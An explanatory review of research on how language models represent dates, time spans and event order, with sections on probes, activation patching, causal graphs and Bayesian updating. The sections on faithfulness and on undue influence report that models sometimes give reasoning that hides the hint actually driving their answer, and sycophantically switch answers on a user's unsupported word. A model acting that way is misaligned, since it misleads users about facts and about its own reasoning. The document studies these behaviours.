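# Causal and Temporal Structure in Language Model Reasoning, and How Context Steers It

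## How a model turns context into an answer, and when a change of answer is warranted

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about dates, causes and probabilities. Each answer depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers, including instructions, conversation, documents and tool results. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the context changes, and the answer can change with it. Sometimes the new text contains evidence that should change the answer, and sometimes a user has only sounded sure or rephrased the question.

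### From text to the next token

The model first cuts its context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to what was already there, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

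new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

The model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. It uses the last token's hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The Berlin Wall fell in", most of the probability should go to 1989. The program then either samples a token or picks the most probable one (*Failure by Interference*, 2025), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

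A forward pass is one run through a model's layers, and it allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that the largest model in Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, can perform at most 11,662 elementary operations in sequence per pass. Longer texts barely raise this limit. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token, which the next pass takes in as part of the context. A model that writes out its working (a "chain of thought") can therefore carry out longer calculations than one that must answer at once.

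How much it helps a model to reason before answering depends on the question. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three small open models the same questions twice, once with room for little more than the answer and once with room for 2,048 tokens of reasoning. With the extra room, Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 39.9% to 93.8% correct on GSM8K, which contains multi-step school arithmetic problems, but only from 94.5% to 95.2% on ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions. The science questions may need fewer steps, though Kurtulush acknowledges that the models could have seen them in training. On a programming test, the smallest Qwen model scored 28.7 points lower when it had room to reason. Findings about what a small model computes before an immediate answer may therefore be of little use for understanding a system that reasons for pages first.

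A model's written reasoning also may not be what produced its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the final answer while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do better than other models, but in earlier tests that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews, they still acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

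### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Researchers can use three kinds of evidence to learn how a model reaches an answer. The easiest to collect is behavioural evidence, which comes from changing something in the prompt and recording what happens to the output. This method works on any system, including commercial ones whose weights are secret, so most results on frontier models are behavioural. Its weakness, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that two models can give identical answers through quite different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input.

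A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property, such as the year an event took place, from a model's hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states for many prompts, labels each with the property, and fits the probe to them. If the probe does well on new prompts, the hidden states contain information about the property. A flexible enough probe can learn almost anything, so careful researchers also fit the same probe to random labels and report how much better the probe does on the real ones.

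A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls it "less obvious" what else the probe shows. In particular, it does not show that the model uses the information. The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three middle units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit will recover i + j perfectly, yet overwriting that unit with 100 would leave the output at 9. Large models can also carry information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

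To find out whether the information matters, the researcher has to change it. In activation patching, the researcher replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another prompt. For example, the researcher runs "A woman born in 1950 turned 30 in the year" and saves the hidden state at the birth year in some middle layer, then runs the same sentence with 1960 and swaps in the saved state at the same place. If the answer moves from 1990 towards 1980, the patched state carries information that affects the answer. The researcher measures the effect as the change in some score for the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for 1980 and 1990. The researcher can also patch only the part of the hidden state that a probe reads, which tests directly whether the model uses that part.

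Patching also has limits. If it doesn't change the output, the model may still be using the information, because models often carry it along several routes and the unpatched routes can compensate. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to six billion parameters, found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the output could lead to different conclusions. Patching requires access to the hidden states, so outside researchers mostly apply it to small open models.

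### Causal graphs and the three levels of question

Reading a property does not show that it matters, because correlation does not establish causation. A causal graph makes this distinction visible by joining variables with arrows, each running from a cause to its effect.

Suppose Anna takes the train to work. Snow makes the train late and makes Anna wear boots. A late train or a failed alarm clock makes her late for work. The causal graph has four arrows: snow → boots, snow → late train, late train → late for work, failed alarm → late for work.

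Snow is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose it snows on 20% of winter mornings. The train is late on 60% of snowy mornings and 10% of the rest, and Anna wears boots on 90% of snowy mornings and 10% of the rest. Then the train is late on about 45% of the mornings when she wears boots and about 11% of the mornings when she does not, so her boots predict the delay even though they have no effect on it.

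Anna can be late for work because her alarm failed or because her train was delayed. Her lateness is a collider, an effect with two or more separate causes. Over all mornings, the alarm and the train are unrelated. But among the mornings when she was late, if the train ran on time, the alarm probably failed. Selecting cases by a shared effect creates a correlation between independent causes.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and each asks something different about Anna's mornings.

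- Association: is the train late more often when Anna wears boots? Yes, 45% of the time against 11%. Records of past mornings are enough to answer this.
- Intervention: if someone made Anna wear boots every day, how often would the train be late? Pearl writes do(X) for setting a variable from outside, as in an experiment, instead of observing its value. Under do(boots) the train is late on 20% of mornings, exactly as often as before.
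- Counterfactual: this morning the train was late and so was Anna. Would she have been on time if the train had been? That depends on whether her alarm went off today, and no average over other mornings can settle it.

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) phrases the last two in everyday words as "What if I do...?" and "What if I had done...?" It also separates general causal claims (smoking raises the risk of lung cancer) from particular ones (smoking caused this patient's cancer). Many tests of language models use particular claims about a situation described in a few sentences. In these tests, "intervention" usually means an action that someone in the situation might take, which is looser than Pearl's sense.

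*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of the models themselves fall on the same three levels. A probe gives an association. The hidden state it reads may be like Anna's boots, with something in an earlier layer causing both that state and the answer. Patching is an intervention, so it supports a claim about the average effect of that particular change on the prompts tested. Claiming that an untried change to the model would have changed a particular answer requires stronger evidence than either. Joshi and colleagues find that published work often draws conclusions at a higher level than its evidence supports.

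### Reading order, event order and causal order

Questions about time and cause bring a further difficulty, because a text need not tell events in the order in which they happened. Consider three sentences about Anna:

*Anna fed the cat at seven. She got to work forty minutes late. Snow had blocked the railway line overnight.*

The reading order, the order in which the passages appear in the context, is cat, lateness, snow. The event order is snow, cat, lateness. The causal order runs from snow to lateness and does not include the cat.

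Causes do not come after their effects, so causal order cannot contradict event order. But it is sparser, because only a few of the many events that precede an outcome bring it about. A model that went by reading order would put the cat first and the snow last. A model that got the event order right but assumed that the last event before the outcome caused it would wrongly name the cat as the cause. A test can only catch such errors if it uses a story in which reading order, event order and causal order differ. In a story that runs straight from cause to effect, all three agree, so a correct answer does not show which one the model relied on.

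### How far a remark should move an answer

Now suppose the context contains an opinion. A question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model gives A a probability of 90%. The user, who is right on 60% of such questions, says the answer is B. What probability should the model now give A?

Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The rule is:

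odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. If A is true, the user says B only when mistaken, which happens 40% of the time. If B is true, the user says B 60% of the time. The ratio is therefore 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Multiplying the prior odds of 9 to 1 by two thirds gives 6 to 1, so the probability of A should fall to about 86%.

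The remark favours B by only 1.5 to 1, so it should move the model a little and leave A the answer by a wide margin. B becomes the likelier answer only if the evidence favours it by more than 9 to 1, so a model that switches to B has given the remark far too much weight.

That is undue influence, a shift in an answer larger than the evidential value of what caused it. Log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), are convenient for measuring it because the log odds contributed by independent pieces of evidence add up. In natural logarithms, the model starts at 2.20 and the user's remark is worth −0.41. The same user repeating the remark adds no further evidence, so it would take six such users, each judging independently, to make B the better answer.

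The definition of undue influence concerns the size of the shift, not whether the new answer is correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support available when the model makes it. If a model switches to B on the user's word, the influence is undue even if B turns out to be correct. A shift caused by a user's unsupported false belief is called factual sycophancy.

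In practice, the model isn't told that a user is right 60% of the time, and Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging revisions without supposing that models compute it. The standard is useful even when the numbers are vague. In the example, a user who was right 80% of the time would lower the probability of A only to 69%, and a user would have to be right at least 90% of the time to justify the switch. The model's initial 90% for A also needs careful interpretation. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" only for the probability a model gives when asked, and makes no claim about anything behind it. Whether a model's stated probabilities fit together under the rules of probability, which is called coherence, is a separate question. A single changed answer is also weak evidence of a faulty update, because a model that sampled its answers in proportion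 to its probabilities would still say B about one time in seven after updating correctly on the 60% user.

Some sensitivity to context is warranted because, as Atwell and colleagues stress, a user's opinion is itself evidence. A model that stayed at exactly 90% after the remark would also be wrong, if only slightly. The error of ignoring a source grows with the source's reliability. Had B come from a reference work that is right 95% of the time on such questions, the odds on A should have dropped from 9:1 to about 1:2, and the model should have switched to B. Changes that carry no information about the answer, such as a synonym in the question or an irrelevant detail, have a likelihood ratio of 1, so any shift they cause is undue.

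## How models represent dates, years and time spans

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, that they could predict the release dates of songs, films and books by running their names through a language model and fitting a linear probe to its hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the probe works, the hidden states for later works lie further along a particular direction than those for earlier works.

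The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of the variation in the true dates that its predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average date)

R² is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average date and 1 for one that predicts every date perfectly. If the release dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, an R² of 0.9 still leaves a typical error of about six years. R² has to be measured on works that were not used to fit the probe. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, held out half of the works for this when refitting the probe to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

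The phrase "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" does not include the year 1975, so the date information must come from the model's weights. The probe shows only that the hidden states contain this information. It provides little evidence about dates that appear in the context, which reach the model as strings of characters.

### From characters to a year

A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, has no special rules for dates. It can split a year or a month name into several tokens, which the model's layers then have to combine. The tokeniser for Google's Gemma 3 splits 2034 into 2, 0, 3 and 4, and it splits Oktoba, the word for October in the West African language Hausa, into three tokens. The tokeniser for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, splits 2002 into 200 and 2.

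Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, score this damage with a date fragmentation ratio. They compare a model's tokens with a reference split that keeps the year, month, day and separators whole:

F = 0.2 × (a unit such as the year is in pieces) + 0.2 × (a separator is missing) + 0.1 × (extra tokens) + 0.5 × (structural divergence)

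The first two terms are either 0 or 1. The third measures how many more tokens the model's split has than the reference split, and the fourth is a cosine distance between the two splits. The weights come from a regression on human ratings of how severe various splits looked. With Gemma's tokeniser, "October 10, 2034" scores 0.53 and its Hausa equivalent scores 0.78. The ratio can be sensitive to date format. In English, "10 October 2034" scores 0.75, although the tokeniser splits its digits the same way.

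To test whether fragmentation matters, Bhatia and colleagues took 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote each version in four date formats, including Islamic and Chinese lunar dates. They gave the resulting 15,000 questions to 20 models and asked for answers without written reasoning. GPT-4o averaged 62.7% correct. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% in English to 41.3% in Hausa, and Qwen 3 4B from 54.7% to 9.0%. Qwen 3 14B averaged only 16.8%, far below the smaller Qwen 3 4B, so the scores probably also reflect how well each model answers without written reasoning.

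The team's second measure was linearity. For each year from 1990 to 2024, they averaged the hidden states that a model computed for dates in that year. They then fitted a linear probe to the averages and recorded its R². They fitted similar probes for months and days, but the year probe's R² usually tracked accuracy best.

In English, models with higher linearity tended to answer more questions correctly (r = 0.77), but in Hausa the two were almost unrelated (r = 0.10). Fragmentation, by contrast, was strongly correlated with lower accuracy in date arithmetic in Hausa (−0.97) but only weakly in English (−0.17). A regression over 285,000 answers from 19 of the models, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, showed the same pattern. Linearity was the stronger predictor in the high-resource languages (English, German and Chinese), with a standardised coefficient of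 0.087 against 0.009 for fragmentation. Fragmentation was the stronger predictor in the low-resource languages, with a coefficient of −0.126.

"Low-resource" here means only Arabic and Hausa, which differ greatly in how much text is available. The web corpus that Bhatia and colleagues use as a guide has 28 GB of Arabic, 47 GB of Chinese and 0.3 GB of Hausa. Heavier fragmentation also cannot explain why Hausa is harder than English, because all 14 tokenisers they compared fragment ordinary Gregorian dates more in English than in Hausa, on average. Llama 3's tokeniser, for example, has an average fragmentation score of 0.34 on English and 0.12 on Hausa. Bhatia and colleagues speculate that fragmented English dates appear so often in training that models learn to reassemble them, which would mean that practice with the fragments matters more than their number.

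The linearity result shows that the hidden states encode the year. Linearity also correlates with accuracy, but this doesn't establish that models use the encoding to calculate, since better training could both make the encoding more linear and improve arithmetic.

### A year variable that controls verb tense

One way to test whether a model uses the year is to check which verb tense it predicts. "In 1960 there" should be followed by "was", and "In 2040 there" by "will". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of OLMo 2 7B's hidden state that determines which verb it predicts.

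Suppose a model is given "In 1960, there" and favours "was". The researchers take the hidden state at the year's last token and replace only its component along one direction with the corresponding component from "In 2040, there". The swap succeeds if the model now favours "is" or "will". This is a form of activation patching in which the direction is learned. Distributed alignment search adjusts the direction over 20,480 pairs of prompts to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. The researchers then count successes on 1,024 new pairs.

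A single direction was enough to control tense from layer 4 to layer 22 of the model's 32 layers. Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the same share in which the tense was not supposed to change. The search for a direction failed completely on a network with random weights. Taking the value from phrases such as "In summary there" mostly failed too.

This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but the test has only two outcomes, past and not past. It shows that the direction encodes whether a year is in the past, but not that the model uses it to tell 1850 from 1950.

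In early layers, ordinary four-digit numbers occupy the same subspace as years, so the name "year variable" is too narrow there. In a further control, the researchers took the value from numbers in sums, such as the 1789 in "732 − 1 + 1789 is", and put it into the sentences about years. The verb took the expected tense every time at layer 4, and success stayed above 90% up to layer 8 before falling to 35% by layer 20 and zero by layer 30. The model therefore separates dates from quantities only in later layers, and a probe that reads "the year" from an early layer may be reading just a number.

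### Which year counts as now

The point where the verb tense changes also gives an estimate of the model's current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues define the current year as the first for which present and future forms together are more probable than past forms. In 13 base models, which have not been trained as assistants, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

When asked directly for the current year, the base version of OLMo 2 1B gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely across ten phrasings, which differed from the year implied by its use of tense. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 to all ten, which matched both the end of its training data and the most common year in the conversations. The year implied by its use of tense was then within about a year of its direct answer.

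The two estimates agreed, but they depended on the input differently and responded differently to new information. When the researchers disabled small groups of layers at one token at a time in OLMo 2 7B, the choice of tense depended mainly on the year token. For the direct question, the tokens and layers that mattered changed with the phrasing. The researchers also tested a version of OLMo 2 1B fine-tuned with a date in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. They gave it each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. It named the right year in 94.6% of cases but switched tense at the right year in only 1.7%. With 1988 in the prompt, it answered 1988 but still preferred the past tense for every year up to 2021.

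Changing the weights did not bring the two together either. These are the results for versions of OLMo 2 1B when the target year was 2058:

| Method | Year the model names | Year at which its verbs leave the past tense |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt giving the year | 2058 | 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on text with later years | 2058 | 2050 |
| Editing weights to change the stated year | 2058 | 2022 |
| Editing weights to change verb tense | 2023 | 2060 |

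The fine-tuned model came fairly close on both, but fine-tuning towards 2223 changed only the stated year, and the switch in tense stayed at 2022.

Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen 3.5 27B named the prompted year every time and matched its verb tenses to the year for 53.3% of the target years. No other model in the comparison, which included Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, matched its tenses for more than 40%.

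These models update too little on a date in the system prompt, even though it is strong evidence about today's date. Recalled facts gave yet another estimate of the current year. When the researchers asked the two base OLMo 2 models for the latest Olympic host, Nobel laureate or president, 81% of the answers were real but out of date, and only 4% were right for 2023. So these models do not hold a consistent current year. A model can state today's date correctly and still write, or recall office-holders, as if it were another year.

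A reference year also shows up when models compare dates. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared three ways to predict the ratings: the difference between the logarithms of the two years, the number of digits that differ, and a distance that depends on a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the last of these is

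distance = | log |R − i| − log |R − j| |

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms add. With R at 2025, the years 2015 and 2005 are 0.69 apart in natural logarithms, while 1825 and 1815 are only 0.05 apart. This distance predicted the ratings best in most of the models. When the prompt called the same figures numbers instead of years, the plain logarithmic distance usually did best.

Li and colleagues fixed the reference point, R, at 2025 before fitting. Their separate estimates of R for the five models with a fairly clear reference point were 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024, so "the recent past" describes the reference point better than 2025 does.

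Li and colleagues found that roughly 1% of feed-forward neurons in the ten open models responded much more strongly to "Year:" followed by four digits than to "Number:" followed by the same digits. In the larger models, the most selective of these neurons were, on average, least active near the reference year and more active on either side. Probes on the Qwen models recovered numerical distance in the early layers and distance from the reference year in later layers. That agrees with the tense experiment, in which years were hard to tell from other numbers at first. But the study did not intervene on the neurons or the probe directions, so these results show only that the information is present.

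### Curves, loops and steering

A straight line is the simplest layout for years, but a linear probe can predict the year accurately even if the years do not lie on one. If they did lie on a line, a linear probe could recover only quantities that rise or fall steadily with the year. It could not pick out the 1970s, because that requires a score that rises and then falls.

Modell uses this fact to find the actual shape. Modell's "Manifold Probe" searches for all the functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well, whereas an ordinary probe predicts only the year itself. It then finds the corresponding directions in the hidden state. In layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself. Several others were also predictable, and together they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works.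 The years therefore lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions.

To test whether the model uses this curve, Modell steered the model by adding the vector for a chosen year to the hidden state at the last token of a title, then recorded which release year the model gave. The test covered 1,400 songs, films and books. Adding the vector at an early or middle layer raised the probability of a year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade the work came out. It dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Outside the 1950s, steering hardly affected the model's ability to complete the sentence with a year.

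This is evidence that the model uses the dates it represents, though Modell claims only some success, and the effect varied a good deal with the target year. In the late layers, dates are about as readable as in the middle of the network, but changing them at the title no longer affects the answer. Later tokens have probably already picked up the date information by then.

Weekdays and months repeat, so a loop is their natural layout. Researchers had already found a circle of weekdays in hidden states. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what that circle does. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 hidden states for each correct answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop in calendar order, with Sunday next to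 Monday. The months also formed a loop, while people's ages and the letters of the alphabet lay along open curves.

The model's output probabilities had the same shape. When the answer was Friday, most of the probability went to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Distances around the weekday loop in the hidden states correlated with distances in the outputs at r = 0.99, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.89. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

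Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the hidden state with points on a path from one day to another. On a path around the loop, the most probable answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On a straight path, which cuts across the middle of the loop, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. The team measured how far the outputs were from the model's normal ones, and the straight path scored about three times worse for both weekdays and months.

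The model's answers therefore depend on position around the loop. But layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the model may already have computed the answer by then. The experiment is thus better evidence of how the model represents its answer than of how it counts four days on from Monday.

### How far away an event is

A phrase like "in five years" names a time span, which need not correspond to any calendar date. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied such spans in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote roughly 500 sentences about awaited events, each in ten versions that differed only in the time phrase, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". For each layer, they trained a probe on separate prompts to distinguish short time horizons from long ones. They then measured how far along the probe's direction the average hidden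 state for each phrase lay.

The positions fitted a logarithmic curve:

position = a × log(days) + b

The average R² across layers ranged from 0.905 in Pythia 12B to 0.954 in Qwen 3 14B. On a logarithmic scale, the step from tomorrow to next week is slightly larger than the step from a century to five centuries. Human perception of many quantities, such as brightness, follows a similar rule, called the Weber–Fechner law.

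The evidence supports only a roughly logarithmic curve. The ten phrases are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a model that only ranked them from first to tenth would produce nearly the same curve. The logarithm fitted better than plain rank in 97.4% of the layer-by-layer comparisons, but the average margin was within the range Gupta and Shenk treat as inconclusive. Two curves that are more flexible, and can level off for spans of centuries, fitted clearly better than the logarithm. The curve also describes only one direction in the hidden state. In the full hidden state, the path through the ten averages is bent, and in the middle layers it is three to five times as long as the straight line between its ends.

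The fit shows that the hidden states contain information about the time span. Gupta and Shenk used patching to test whether the models use that information. They changed a hidden state only along the line from the average state for short horizons to the average state for long ones, and this altered the output in six of the seven models. It had almost no effect in the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, and they cannot tell whether that reflects the model or a fault in the run. Since this test moves the model only between short and long, it does not show that anything depends on the logarithmic spacing.

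They also compared individual attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. For each model, they listed the ten heads from which a probe could best read the time span and the ten that most affected the output when patched. With explicit time phrases, the two lists shared no heads in six models and one head in the seventh. In most of the models, much of the effect on the answer came from the feed-forward parts.

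A probe on Pythia 12B's hidden states distinguished short time horizons from long ones with 99% accuracy. But when Gupta and Shenk asked the model to label the same kind of sentence "short" or "long", it was right 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

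## How models track the order of events

A reader can tell which of two passages came earlier in a novel by remembering roughly how far into the book each one was, or by working it out from the plot, because the inquest has to follow the murder. A language model could use either method. Remembering position requires only the reading order, while working from the plot requires some grasp of the order of events.

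### Memory for reading order

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave this task to people and models, using Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They recruited 97 people from the reading site Goodreads who had finished the book within the past 30 days. Each person saw about ten pairs of 50-word passages. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct. Each model received the whole novel, about 93,000 tokens long, then two passages copied from it and the question of which came first. The researchers removed dates and chapter numbers from the text. They also asked each question twice with the labels A and B swapped, so that a preference for one letter would not affect the score.

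People and models judged the same 296 pairs of passages. Accuracy was near chance for passages close together and rose with the distance between them. Both models reached at least 70% on passages far apart. The smaller model did not differ significantly from people at any distance, while the larger one did better than people on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. The models' errors are more surprising than the people's because the models still had the entire text in their context.

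To test whether the models were using the plot, the researchers cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks. They made four shuffled versions and drew 600 new pairs from each. In these versions the inquest can come before the murder, so a model that relied on the plot would often be wrong. Neither model's accuracy changed significantly at any distance, so both seem to have relied mainly on the passages' positions in the document. The result also makes it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the novel in training.

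### A time code and the head that restores it

Pink and colleagues then looked for where the models store this position. In each layer, every attention head computes a value vector, a short list of numbers, for each token. The head's output at a later token is a weighted average of the value vectors up to that point. When a passage reappears in the question, a head that attends to its first occurrence can therefore retrieve information from the value vectors there. If that information includes the passage's position in the document, the model can compare the positions of the two passages.

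The team first gave the models 60,000 random English nouns, which have an order but no plot. For each head, they averaged the vectors over each 50-word segment and found the direction along which these averages varied most. In other documents, including a House of Commons transcript, they then tested whether sorting the segments by their position along that direction restored their original order.

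One attention head stood out in each model, head 11 of layer 8 in the smaller model and head 21 of layer 14 in the larger one. Each head encoded the order of passages along a single direction, both when the model first read a passage and when the passage reappeared, so one number per passage served as a time code. At the second occurrence, the head placed 64% of its attention on the first occurrence in the smaller model and 39% in the larger one.

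When the researchers switched off rotary position encoding, the built-in signal for token positions in Llama models, the smaller model still contained the code, along a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.69). The code in that model therefore does not depend entirely on that signal. A network with random weights contained little of the code, so the model probably acquires it in training.

These findings show that the head carries the information. To test whether the models use it, the researchers removed the time code from the head's output, and only at the tokens of the two repeated passages:

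new output = output − (output · w) w

Here w is a unit vector in the time direction, and the dot product measures how much of the output lies along it. Removing the time component lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% in both models, to near chance. In the smaller model, no other head was necessary for high accuracy, and multiplying the time component by 1.75 instead of removing it raised accuracy by up to 9%. This is good evidence that the models use the code for this task.

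There is less evidence for other models and tasks. In tests with only 8,000 tokens of context, removing the corresponding head lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral 7B and from 65% to 60% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Pink and colleagues also had the smaller Llama model order four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They scored the result with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Removing the head cut τ from 0.31 to 0.11 with 25,000 words of context, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 with 500 words, which suggests that the model has other ways to keep track of order over short distances.

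### Sorting historical events

When a prompt lists historical events in random order, a model can't use their position in the text to order them, so it has to use what it knows about when they happened. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) tested this ability in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* because financial researchers often tell a model to forecast using only information from before a certain date. That instruction works only if the model can tell the order in which things happened.

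Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept one event that it dated correctly for each year of the twentieth century. They then asked it to sort random selections of these events, with 20 trials for each list length.

| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 |
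| 100 | 0% | 0.66 |

The two scores behave differently because a list is perfect only if every pair in it is in the right order. A τ of 0.88 means that 94% of pairs are right. Ten events make 45 pairs, so about three are still wrong. From 5 to 20 events, the share of correct pairs hardly changes, and the number of perfect lists falls mainly because there are more pairs to get wrong. At 100 events, the sorting itself is clearly worse, with about 17% of pairs in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 had given the right year for every event when asked about each one separately, so the errors do not come from not knowing the dates.

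Events spaced mostly 50 to 200 years apart were only a little easier to order. GPT-4.1 perfectly ordered 55% of five-event lists and 20% of ten-event lists, but none with 15 or more events.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also used lists of US presidents, leaving out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. GPT-4.1 perfectly ordered 87% of lists of five, 36% of lists of ten and 10% of lists of 20. Its average τ was 0.93 on random lists of 20 but 1.00 on the full list of 43. In 95% of the trials with the full list, the model also added presidents who were not in the prompt, who could only have been Cleveland and Trump. It was probably reciting a memorised list, which is easier than sorting an arbitrary part of it.

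Reasoning before the answer removed almost all of these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, did about as badly as GPT-4.1 when it answered at once, but it ordered every list of presidents perfectly when it had up to 5,000 tokens in which to think. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed the same contrast as its reasoning effort increased:

| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Lists of 2 to 43 presidents in perfect order |
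|---|---|
| Minimal | Falls quickly as lists grow, as with GPT-4.1 |
| Low | 100% at every length except 25, where it was 95% |
| Medium | 100% at every length |
| High | 100% at every length |

In one reasoning trace, Claude wrote out the presidents' terms of office, marked those who were not on the list, and then gave the order. Once the dates are in the context, the task is mostly sorting numbers. This fits the general advantage of written reasoning on problems with many steps, though a single trace is weak evidence of how the model found its answers.

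The perfect scores are limited evidence because Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested the reasoning models only on presidents, whose order is among the best-known lists in American history. They did not test these models on the lists of up to 100 events that GPT-4.1 had failed. Newer models have replaced both systems, but this test could not show any improvement because GPT-5 scored 100% at medium effort.

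Two harder tasks revealed other weaknesses in models that answered immediately. In one, the model received a list of all 43 presidents and had to pick out those born in Ohio or Virginia before sorting them. GPT-4.1 never picked the right set in 100 trials. Claude 3.7 picked it in 2 trials without extended thinking and 98 with it, and GPT-5 at medium effort picked it every time. In the other task, GPT-4.1 had to say whether several presidents had all been alive at the same time. When given batches of six groups whose members' lifetimes did overlap, it recognised the overlap in 87% of pairs but only 62% of groups of four.

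More reasoning helps less when the model does not know the dates. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on documents that change over time, describes a question about a baggage allowance for airline crew that rose from 100 to 300 dollars and later fell to 150. Without the documents, all nine models in the comparison ordered the amounts from smallest to largest. With the dated documents in the context, eight of the nine gave the right order. This is only one example, but it shows how a model can give a plausible but wrong order by relying on a general expectation, in this case that allowances rise over time.

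### Whether the training objective has a direction

Models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, but Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that this training does not itself teach them which way time runs. On this view, the training objective favors neither direction, and any sense of direction has to come from the text or from later training.

The argument begins with the rules of probability. A model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it. But the probability of several things occurring together can be split up in any order. On Anna's winter mornings, for instance, it snows 20% of the time, and she wears boots on 90% of snowy mornings and 26% of all mornings:

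- starting with snow: P(snow) × P(boots, given snow) = 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- starting with boots: P(boots) × P(snow, given boots) = 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.18

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved the general version of this for perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−log P(text) / number of tokens)

If a model has learned the true probabilities, its perplexity is the same whether it predicts the tokens forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order.

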